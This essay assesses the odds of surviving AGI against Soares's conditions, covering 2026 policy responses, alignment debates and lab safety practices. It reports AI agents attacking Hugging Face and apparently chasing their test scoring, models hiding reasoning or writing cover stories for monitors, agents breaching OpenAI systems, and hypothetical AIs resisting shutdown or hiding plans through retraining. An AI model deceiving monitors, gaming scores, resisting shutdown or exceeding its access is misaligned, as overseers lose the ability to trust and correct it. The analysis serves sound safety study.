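The most direct official response came from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If the state wins, careless testing will become more expensive for every developer without a new law. But the court has not yet ruled, and the case concerns what OpenAI did in July, not what developers may build next.

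Several states also have new laws on frontier AI, but these are poor evidence that governments responded to the break-ins. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, the month of the attack, so legislators must have drafted it earlier. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the first two laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). These rules make the public more likely to hear about the next warning, but companies can still build more powerful systems. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue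 of any company the law covers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, which is the kind of response Soares said a warning shot would not produce. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

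International action has been weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a non-binding appeal for countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

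The pessimists were wrong to expect governments to ignore the incidents. Though the incidents killed no one, they prompted a lawsuit by the largest American state and a bill to ban superintelligence. That is more than Soares's 2021 review suggested would happen. He predicted there that a warning shot probably wouldn't "even make a dent" in the momentum behind AI research. He has been right so far about binding limits, since no government has responded to the break-ins by restricting how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

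Less than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, which is a short time for legislation. After COVID, the United States took more than six years to stop funding research that hardly anyone profits from. If Congress takes as long over AI, it will respond to the events of July 2026 in late 2032.

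## What technical work would have to succeed?

Unless a government limits how powerful an AI system may be, survival in Soares's model depends on people learning to align one. His five technical conditions concern who does this work, whether they see the lethal problems in time, how productive they are, how much they can divide up the work, and how much of it they finish before there is an AGI to study.

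In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares described alignment as a normal scientific field to master, perhaps somewhat trickier than physics. He called "flatly false" the common assumption that he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily hard. In his list of lethalities from the same year, Yudkowsky similarly thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also set a low standard for success, and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Both men expect failure because of the order in which the problems arrive, the time available, and what researchers choose to work on.

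### The first critical try

Scientists usually solve hard problems after many failed attempts. Yudkowsky argued that alignment allows this only while AI systems are weak. At some point a developer will run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, for instance one that could get onto the internet and pay somebody to assemble the ingredients of microscopic machines. He called this the first critical try. If it fails, nobody will be left to try again. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were any good.

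Developers train a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model. They can't let a model try to kill its operators so that they can penalise the attempt, because the attempt might succeed. So they have to train it on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous situations it has never encountered.

Christiano accepted that the first critical try has to succeed, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he objected that Yudkowsky often slides from this to a different claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. He thought alignment differs from other research because nobody is forced to finish it. A company can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it can continue until it builds something lethal. He thought this made the problem much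 harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects anonymous comments from eight team members on each item in Yudkowsky's list. Those who commented on the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try mostly agreed with it, though two found it misleading for Christiano's reason. One member rejected the argument about training, asking why developers would count on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous situations when they could train for it there too. Christiano likewise saw no need for one big leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

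Gradual training helps only if developers can tell after each step whether the system is still aligned. A system that behaves well because it is being monitored would pass every check until it was powerful enough that monitoring no longer constrained it. Gradual training therefore depends on developers being able to detect deception and on each step being small.

### The sharp left turn

Soares expected one of the steps to be enormous. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which some team's AI starts to generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats, and its alignment turns out at the same moment to have been shallow. The AI need not rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

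His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and hunger and sexual desire did that well enough. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they went on to invent condoms. Their abilities had generalised far beyond the conditions that produced them, but their "alignment" with natural selection had not.

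Soares thinks AI training has the same asymmetry. Many tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to reason, because a false belief leads to bad predictions whatever the system wants. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, since a system can pursue almost any goal competently. Better reasoning may even undo earlier training, such as training to accept shutdown, because a system that thinks clearly will notice that it can achieve very little once it is switched off. Yudkowsky compared training an AI to accept shutdown with training a system that is good at arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The training might hold on familiar problems, but he expected it to break on new ones.

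Soares imagined a team called OpenMind to show how this could mislead a careful developer. The team trains its AI to leave video games when certain characters ask it to, to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, so the team concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. What it learned about seeing the world accurately still works, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

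Christiano considered evolution a weak analogy, because people can deliberately shape an AI's training, while natural selection had no foresight. He preferred the analogy of animal breeding. If someone had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, he thought, they would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of humans today. The DeepMind researchers were divided on whether abilities generalise further than alignment. One mostly agreed that they do, but still saw hope because humans can apply their values to new situations and an AGI might too.

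Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that an AI which gets 90% of the way to understanding how its microscopic machines will work does not get 90% of the effect. Carlsmith questioned whether the change would be that sudden, and used aeroplanes as a comparison. There is a sharp difference between flying and not flying, but the first powered planes in 1903 covered only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic. If AI develops like this, researchers will have years of useful evidence from systems close to the real thing. Soares replied that a near miss would be good for many things but would not "90%-save the world". That is a reasonable point about using such a system to prevent disaster, but it doesn't show that the system would be a poor thing to study, which is what matters for alignment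 research.

Carlsmith was more impressed by Soares's point that even a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't replace skilled work. He found it plausible that making a model ten times larger could produce a similar gap in ability, and that developers could cross it quickly.

A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than abilities. It partly reconciles the two views according to how much an AI works by itself and how much under supervision, which seems to be the right distinction. A system's alignment can grow along with its abilities if people watch and correct it each time it learns to do something new, but if it learns mostly from its own work, as human culture did, its abilities can grow while nobody corrects its goals. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

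Soares admitted that his theory is inconvenient because it predicts little further warning, so people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. So might watching AI pass certain thresholds of ability, though he could not say which, without a sharp left turn.

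AI has become far more capable since then. METR measured progress at Anthropic roughly doubling in speed, which is fast but not one sudden leap. The misbehaviour testers report mostly resembles older misbehaviour, such as cheating to get a better score. So far this counts somewhat against Soares's view. It is weaker evidence about systems that work and learn for long periods with little supervision, which the review's distinction suggests are the most dangerous.

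### "Every single lethal problem"

Soares requires researchers to see "every single lethal problem" far enough ahead to solve it. That makes this one condition conjunctive in itself, because missing a single problem is enough to fail. Christiano counted about 20 technical difficulties in Yudkowsky's list. He also pointed to a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on a line of research he proposed. The report describes at least ten difficulties of similar severity, and about half of them were not on Yudkowsky's list. That makes roughly 25 altogether. If each is lethal and researchers have an independent 95% chance of handling it, the chance that they handle them all is

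0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28.

If there were 25 difficulties, each with an independent 99% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all would be 78%. But a single good method might solve several difficulties at once. If five methods covered five difficulties each, and each method had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance of success would be 0.95⁵, or 77%. The chance of success therefore depends more on how many separate solutions are needed than on how many difficulties are listed.

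Yudkowsky thought some of the problems would be hard to see, such as an AI behaving well to fool its makers. He guessed that this problem would come near the middle if all the alignment problems of superintelligence were ordered by when they first arise. About half of the problems would then first appear in systems that were already hiding things. To deal with such a problem in advance, researchers have to predict it, produce it in a weaker system, and find a solution that still works in the stronger one. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance of dealing with a single problem is only about 51%.

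Christiano answered part of this well by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of the other problems on the list, but if they solve it, they can observe those problems in the ordinary way. The hidden problems therefore add less danger than you would expect from their number, as long as researchers can tell that they have solved deception. The DeepMind team largely agreed with Yudkowsky that some problems arise only in dangerous situations. One member called this "misleadingly true", because researchers can create similar examples beforehand. Another said researchers had already done this for AIs that tamper with their own rewards and AIs that learn the wrong goal.

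Reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted, is a useful test of how much it helps to foresee a problem. Yudkowsky warned in his 2022 list that an AI can earn rewards by deceiving the people who give them, and Christiano agreed that probably no reward we could build would be safe for an arbitrarily clever AI to maximise. Researchers therefore saw this problem years ahead, but they have not solved it. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Soares's condition looks too weak as he worded it, because researchers can see a problem long in advance and still not solve it in time.

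Someone can reject much of Yudkowsky's reasoning and still see a serious danger, as Christiano did. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", and that this could well happen through an abrupt coup that people would have little opportunity to resist.

### Who is working on the problem?

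Yudkowsky thought hardly anyone was doing useful work. In his view, most people in the field chose problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. He also thought the field could not recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

Soares reached a similar conclusion in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) by asking whether each of the leading proposals would help keep an AI pointed at a chosen goal through the sharp left turn. One proposal was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objected that nobody knew how to make a very capable AI pursue even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. "Truth" is much harder to define than "diamond", so the proposal assumed a solution to the problem it was meant to solve.

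Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scans might work well up to the apes and then fail when one species invents language and abstract mathematics. He was more favourable to John Wentworth's idea that different minds settle on the same basic concepts because of how the world is structured. If that were true, people might find the concepts inside an alien mind and choose which ones it should pursue. Soares doubted the idea but agreed that the work addressed the right problem.

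He also supported interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, but he thought it would solve the central problem only if three things were true. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after a sharp left turn, the AI's design would have to make it easy to aim, and the tools would have to provide enough understanding to aim it. He summed up the field by saying that humanity was heading for "death by problem not assailed".

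He then named something that would make him more hopeful. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated research programmes, each of which would solve the problem if it worked, he would start to think the odds might be good, even though he expected any given one to fail. The arithmetic supports him. If each programme has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

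1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Survival may require a solution to alignment, but any one of many solutions would do, so this requirement is disjunctive in humanity's favour. As Christiano wrote, "alignment hopes, like alignment concerns, can be disjunctive". He agreed with Soares that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most important technical problems, but he thought that so little effort left the difficulty of alignment mostly unknown. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down, and Christiano considered this weak evidence that none exists.

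People disagree about how many technical AI safety researchers there are now, largely because they disagree about what counts. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, cited an estimate of 300 working full-time. Under Soares's October 2022 post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, one commenter said OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and 100 people working to make AI more capable, but another commenter did not believe the figure of 30.

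The same argument resumed in 2026 over a forum post, *PSA*, which claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. It lists as exceptions ARC, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. By its count, most other safety researchers do less direct work, such as testing what models can do or studying how they go wrong. One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, "fewer than you might think but still far from 'almost nobody'". It included people who improve supervision of current models or study how honesty generalises, and argued that much of this work will stay useful as AI gets stronger. It also described growing interest in aligning slightly superhuman systems first and then "building the plane as we fly it".

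On the broader count, Soares's first technical condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2022. Companies now need alignment work to make their products behave as intended, and that work can affect what they sell. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. But Soares asked for alignment work to be central to how developers build AGI, as well as how they deploy it. A company that trains a model and then finds it too dangerous to release has used its alignment researchers mainly to check the model after it was built.

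Some recent interpretability results are better than pessimists expected. Nick Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. The standard view had been that a single neuron usually mixes several unrelated concepts, which makes it very hard to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

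This makes it more likely that people will one day understand these systems, but it falls well short of Soares's three demands. People could know what each neuron does and still not know what the whole network is planning. One member of the DeepMind team also thought it unclear whether training a model against such tools would remove its bad thoughts or, as Soares feared, only hide them.

### Can AI do the slow work?

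Even a field with plenty of people on the right problems could run out of time. Soares illustrated this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and adding people doesn't speed them up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If something brings it forward by two years, the work cannot be finished, even if the other 900 person-years are already done.

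He thought the slow part would be mostly theoretical. Fields often advance by building on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them but not attached to them, finds better ones. His examples of work that is hard to divide were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He also complained that talented alignment researchers don't "stack". Each new one pursues a new direction, so four times as many people don't finish in a quarter of the time.

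AI might change this by supplying many more researchers and by coordinating their work better. As MIRI noted in 2023, developers use far more computing power to train a capable system than to run it, so a company that has trained one good AI researcher could run many copies. The copies may not be enough, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, because effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. Better systems for coordinating teams of agents raise the second limit, but they cannot split a piece of work that has only one part.

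AI could also make the slow work itself faster. Suppose it can do 80% of the work in one of Soares's 25-year pieces ten times as fast as a person, and cannot help with the rest. The piece then takes

25 × (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) = 7 years.

Even if AI did its share of alignment research instantly, the rest would take five years. Whether the research finishes in time therefore depends heavily on the part that AI cannot do.

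Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI already does a great deal of the research at a leading company. But much of that work may be routine engineering, and the estimate does not measure how well AI does alignment research.

Soares thought that finding the right concepts was the slow part, and choosing what to investigate is closer to that work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But *TasteVal* did not test whether the model could find its own problems.

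A faster pace helps only if alignment gains more from it than the rest of AI research does. Suppose alignment needs N years at the old pace and AGI is T years away. If AI makes alignment research a times faster and the approach to AGI c times faster, alignment finishes first only when

a / c > N / T.

If alignment research has ten years of work to do and five years to do it in, it has to speed up more than twice as much as everything else. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that AI assistants may not achieve this, because an assistant that can help with difficult alignment problems can probably also help the rest of the company build AGI, and an unaligned AGI is likely to be much easier to build than an aligned one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people aim AI probably also helps them make it more capable.

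Christiano was more hopeful, largely because he thinks checking an idea is much easier than having it in virtually every field. If so, people could direct thousands of AIs doing research and keep only their good ideas. Yudkowsky had already argued that nobody can check a plan that depends on facts only the AI understands. This seems too strong for research, since people can test an AI's predictions and ask it to explain its reasoning. Reward hacking is more worrying. An AI that has learned to get high scores without doing what people wanted is a poor candidate for unsupervised work on alignment, where a false result may look much like a true one.

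### Working before the real thing exists

Soares's last technical condition requires much of the work to be done before there is an AGI to study. Researchers in 2026 are better placed for this than he feared, because they can already experiment on systems that do much of what an AGI would do. The value of these experiments is disputed. One commenter on the 2026 post granted that developing theory without being able to test it has a poor historical record. The commenter still preferred that approach, even though it probably won't succeed, because testing theories on a superintelligence would require people to first build something that might kill them.

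Others in that discussion looked for a precedent in nuclear physics. One commenter wrote that the scientists who built the first reactor in Chicago had no developed theory of reactors and learned by trial and error. Another replied that well before any uranium pile could sustain a chain reaction, the scientists had invented control rods and knew that the reaction would grow exponentially once each neutron produced more than one successor on average. The first commenter then conceded that much of this knowledge came from smaller experimental piles built between 1939 and 1941.

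Those piles support Christiano's view that people can learn from weak systems how to handle strong ones. The physicists learned from the piles partly because they knew what to measure and which value marked the start of danger. Alignment researchers have no such agreed measurement. They can count how often a model cheats on a test, but they do not know how low that number must be before it is safe to build a stronger model.

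## What would the first organisation to build AGI have to get right?

A method for aligning AGI would help nobody if the organisation that built the first AGI ignored it or chose a worthless one instead. Soares's last six conditions therefore concern that organisation. Its teams must care about alignment in the right way, its managers must recognise a real solution, and staff who notice danger signs must have enough standing to be heard. The organisation must also avoid splitting into rivals, letting the system out, or giving away the ideas behind it.

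People might care a great deal, but not "in the right way". Soares gave the example of people who think they only need to raise an AGI with kindness, and that any attempt to force human values on it will make it hate us. They would see no reason to do the technical work.

### An endgame like *Catch-22*

Soares gave most of his reasoning in his 2021 *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* One of Carlsmith's premises was that dangerous systems would look at least superficially attractive to deploy. Soares thought they would not need to look very good to be deployed. He expected the last stage of AGI development to resemble *Catch-22*, Joseph Heller's novel about bungling and absurdity in the Second World War, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, a film about soldiers who dutifully carry out a clear mission.

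Soares described a team that catches its AI making plans to kill all humans. The team retrains the system until it no longer seems to be doing so, although safety researchers warn that this removes only what the team's shallow tests can detect. He also imagined worried staff who point out one flaw after another but have too little influence to stop their colleagues from building a hopelessly misaligned system. In his third example, a state already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly, so the team decides that deploying its own unsafe version is the smaller risk. He thought the real failure might be cruder still, such as a team running an AGI without restrictions on computers connected to the internet.

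Nobody in these examples wants a disaster. Soares expected people to feel cornered and, under social and political pressure, to persuade themselves that things looked fine.

The retraining example is dangerous because the team uses the same test to train the system and to judge it. Suppose retraining has a 30% chance of really removing the murderous plans and a 70% chance of only hiding them. If the team keeps retraining until the test comes back clean, it will get a clean result either way, and the chance that the plans are gone is still 30%. Now suppose the team has a second test that it never trains against, which catches hidden plans 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes that test on its first attempt, the chance that the plans are gone rises to

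0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68.

A team in a hurry can lose this benefit. If the system fails the second test and the team retrains it until it passes, that test becomes as uninformative as the first.

Carlsmith thought something like this might happen, but he doubted the extreme version. If Demis Hassabis or Sam Altman saw an AI's plan for tiny robots to burst out of people's bloodstreams, he expected "a substantially bigger freak-out" than a decision to retrain the AI. He was less sure how they would react to subtler signs, and said their reaction would also depend on how hard the companies were racing. He found the example of the reckless state "pretty imaginable".

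Carlsmith is probably right about the blatant case. But a system clever enough to carry out such a plan would have good reason to hide it, so leaders are more likely to face the subtle signs, which he was unsure about. He also expected long delays between building a system and deploying it widely, mostly because of regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology rather than everyone being responsible.

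### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

In 2017 Yudkowsky drafted a more demanding description of a project that could be trusted with AGI. MIRI's staff wanted for years to release it but never managed a revision they were happy with, so they published the draft almost unedited in May 2022. The table summarises the requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022).

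| Dimension | What the project needs |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people with legal and practical control of the technology are trustworthy and understand the alignment problem |
| Research closure | The project can keep its discoveries within a trusted group, and does so by default |
| Strong operational security | Outsiders, including foreign intelligence services, cannot steal the code |
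| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff are credibly committed to the welfare of humanity, now and in the long run |
| Alignment mindset | Someone able to invent deep new safety measures has technical control or almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects alignment to be very hard and dangerous |
| Requisite resources | The project has enough computing power, talent and private insights to stay a year or more ahead of less careful rivals |

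MIRI also wanted developers to be able to explain which problem each part of their system was working on, and why the parts were safe together. In a 2017 summary of its strategy, which Bensinger quoted under the post, MIRI said no existing project met all its conditions, though it saw various ways for one to come to meet them.

Some of these demands conflict. A project usually gets its resources from investors and customers, who want products, and this puts pressure on its commitment to the common good. Secrecy and strong security make a project hard for outsiders to check, so these measures are reassuring only if the people in command deserve trust.

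### Concern at the top, and rules that change

Anthropic is a useful case to compare with this standard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the company has made responsible development a core part of its identity and that Dario Amodei has called for governments to vet the most advanced systems before release.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in posts that Fortune (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Fortune quoted another researcher the same week, who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that the field had only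 "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Soares predicted in 2021 that AI researchers would end up about as competent at alignment as they were then. He looks too pessimistic, at least about Anthropic, where the person in charge of alignment research openly admits that the problem is unsolved. But the researcher in Fortune also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is very close to the situation Soares described.

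A safety framework is meant to help with that pressure. A company publishes in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which precautions it will take when a model has them. Managers then have a rule to follow when a launch is close. But the company can change the rule. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes that include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updates can be improvements, since early thresholds were partly guesses, but when a company revises its own limits as it nears them, it is hard to tell whether it is correcting them or making excuses.

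Keeping a limit can also lose a company business. Early in 2026, after Anthropic had refused on safety grounds to give way in a dispute over military use, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The dispute was about how people would use a working model, so it bears only indirectly on misalignment, but managers at other companies will have noticed what happened to Anthropic after it refused.

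### Who checks the safety case?

Soares requires that the organisation's own bureaucracy be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Since 2022, companies have begun to let outsiders check some of their reasoning. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study that METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

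The reviews have found faults. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument from February that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the model was not capable enough. Reasoning this loose does no harm when a model is too weak to be dangerous, but it could be fatal with a stronger model.

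The August report had a different fault. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that it would have been more informative to tell readers the figure was roughly two than that it was below two.

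The public wording was literally consistent with the estimate, but readers could not tell how close the company was to its own threshold. Anthropic staff had noticed and recorded the warning sign, but the public version left out their doubt. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

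Outside review still depends heavily on the company under review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers worked only from the company's own report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's later study of acceleration went much deeper, though its staff neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so by the time of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

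### Staff who see the danger

An organisation can have excellent reviewers and still miss things. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its safety classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed there for eleven months. It therefore raised its past estimate of one kind of chemical and biological risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A gap in a filter should be much easier to find than a goal that an AI is trying to hide.

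Many employees see danger signs, and several have left. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote of having repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over ethical concerns. These two departures are little evidence about alignment in particular. Coxon's departure in September is more relevant because it was directly about superintelligence.

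Resignations are a biased sample, because a researcher whose warning leads managers to delay a training run stays in the job and never makes the news. But each departure removes someone who was inclined to raise the alarm, and those who remain may be the ones most comfortable with the risks.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provides the broadest evidence about staff who have stayed. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They described widespread doubt that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and models that had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, or thought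 executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was.

The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. This resembles the system in Soares's retraining example, which looks safe because it no longer shows its plans. The behaviour doesn't show that anyone trained the models to do this by punishing bad thoughts, and a model may write a cover story to hide cheating on a test, which is far less serious than planning to kill people. But managers now have less reason to be reassured by a harmless chain of reasoning.

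OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, while Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to add more security.

Anonymous sources cannot show how many employees share these fears, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But their accounts are strong evidence that at least some people inside can detect the warning signs. It is unclear whether these people have what Soares called "very large amounts of social capital", or the near-veto that Yudkowsky wanted for whoever understood alignment best.

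### Models held back

How the companies treat their strongest models partly tests Carlsmith's reply. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model for that reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI brought in new safety practices, and that Altman said the company had always promised to act if abilities outran safety and alignment. The same month, Anthropic concluded that its own best models did not require a pause, provided it followed the safeguards in its report.

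OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. On 1 September, about three weeks after news of the pause, it announced that it would soon release the model broadly. By then it had found that Astra did reach the critical threshold, and it planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

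This reaction was bigger than the one in Soares's story, where a team quietly retrains its system and carries on. But it was short and mostly about what criminals might do with the model. Nobody has reported a leader of an AI company reading a plan for human extinction, so Carlsmith's prediction about that case is untested. He made no firm prediction about subtler signs, and the companies have so far responded to those by pausing, adding precautions and then continuing.

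Anthropic has no plans to release a system it calls Model 2, but its staff use it "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests without intending to sell. The delays Carlsmith expected between building a system and deploying it hardly apply here, because a company can use a model on its own computers without persuading a regulator or a customer.

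Holding a model back from the public mainly protects against misuse. Anthropic argues in its risk report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use, and it told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A misaligned model that helps write the code for its successor is better placed to do lasting damage than one answering customers' questions.

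### Splits and leaks

Soares's remaining conditions are about keeping AGI technology in one place, so that a careful team does not lose its lead. The industry's best-known split came before he wrote, in 2021, when former OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic after disagreements that included how to handle safety. Both companies are now at the frontier, and each adds to the competitive pressure on the other.

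It is hard to say whether this split made ruin more likely. The founders may have done more for safety at their own company than they could have as a dissatisfied minority at OpenAI, and they left long before anyone was close to AGI. But their departure shows how one of Soares's conditions can work against another. Staff who see danger and are ignored have a good reason to leave, and they take what they know with them. An employer can forbid them to copy its code, but California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor.

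Preventing leaks is conjunctive in its own right, because every person with access has to keep the secret. If 1,000 people can reach the code and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking it or letting someone steal it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 50 people it is about 5%. This is the argument for Yudkowsky's small trusted group, but a small group also has fewer people who might notice a problem. Soares was thinking of leaks by humans, but OpenAI's agents have since breached some of the company's internal systems, so a project now also has to guard its secrets against its own AI.

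The ideas behind a system are harder to protect than the system itself. Since Chinese developers of open-weight models are only some months behind, either the important ideas are getting out or other people can find them independently. Better secrecy would help only in the first case.

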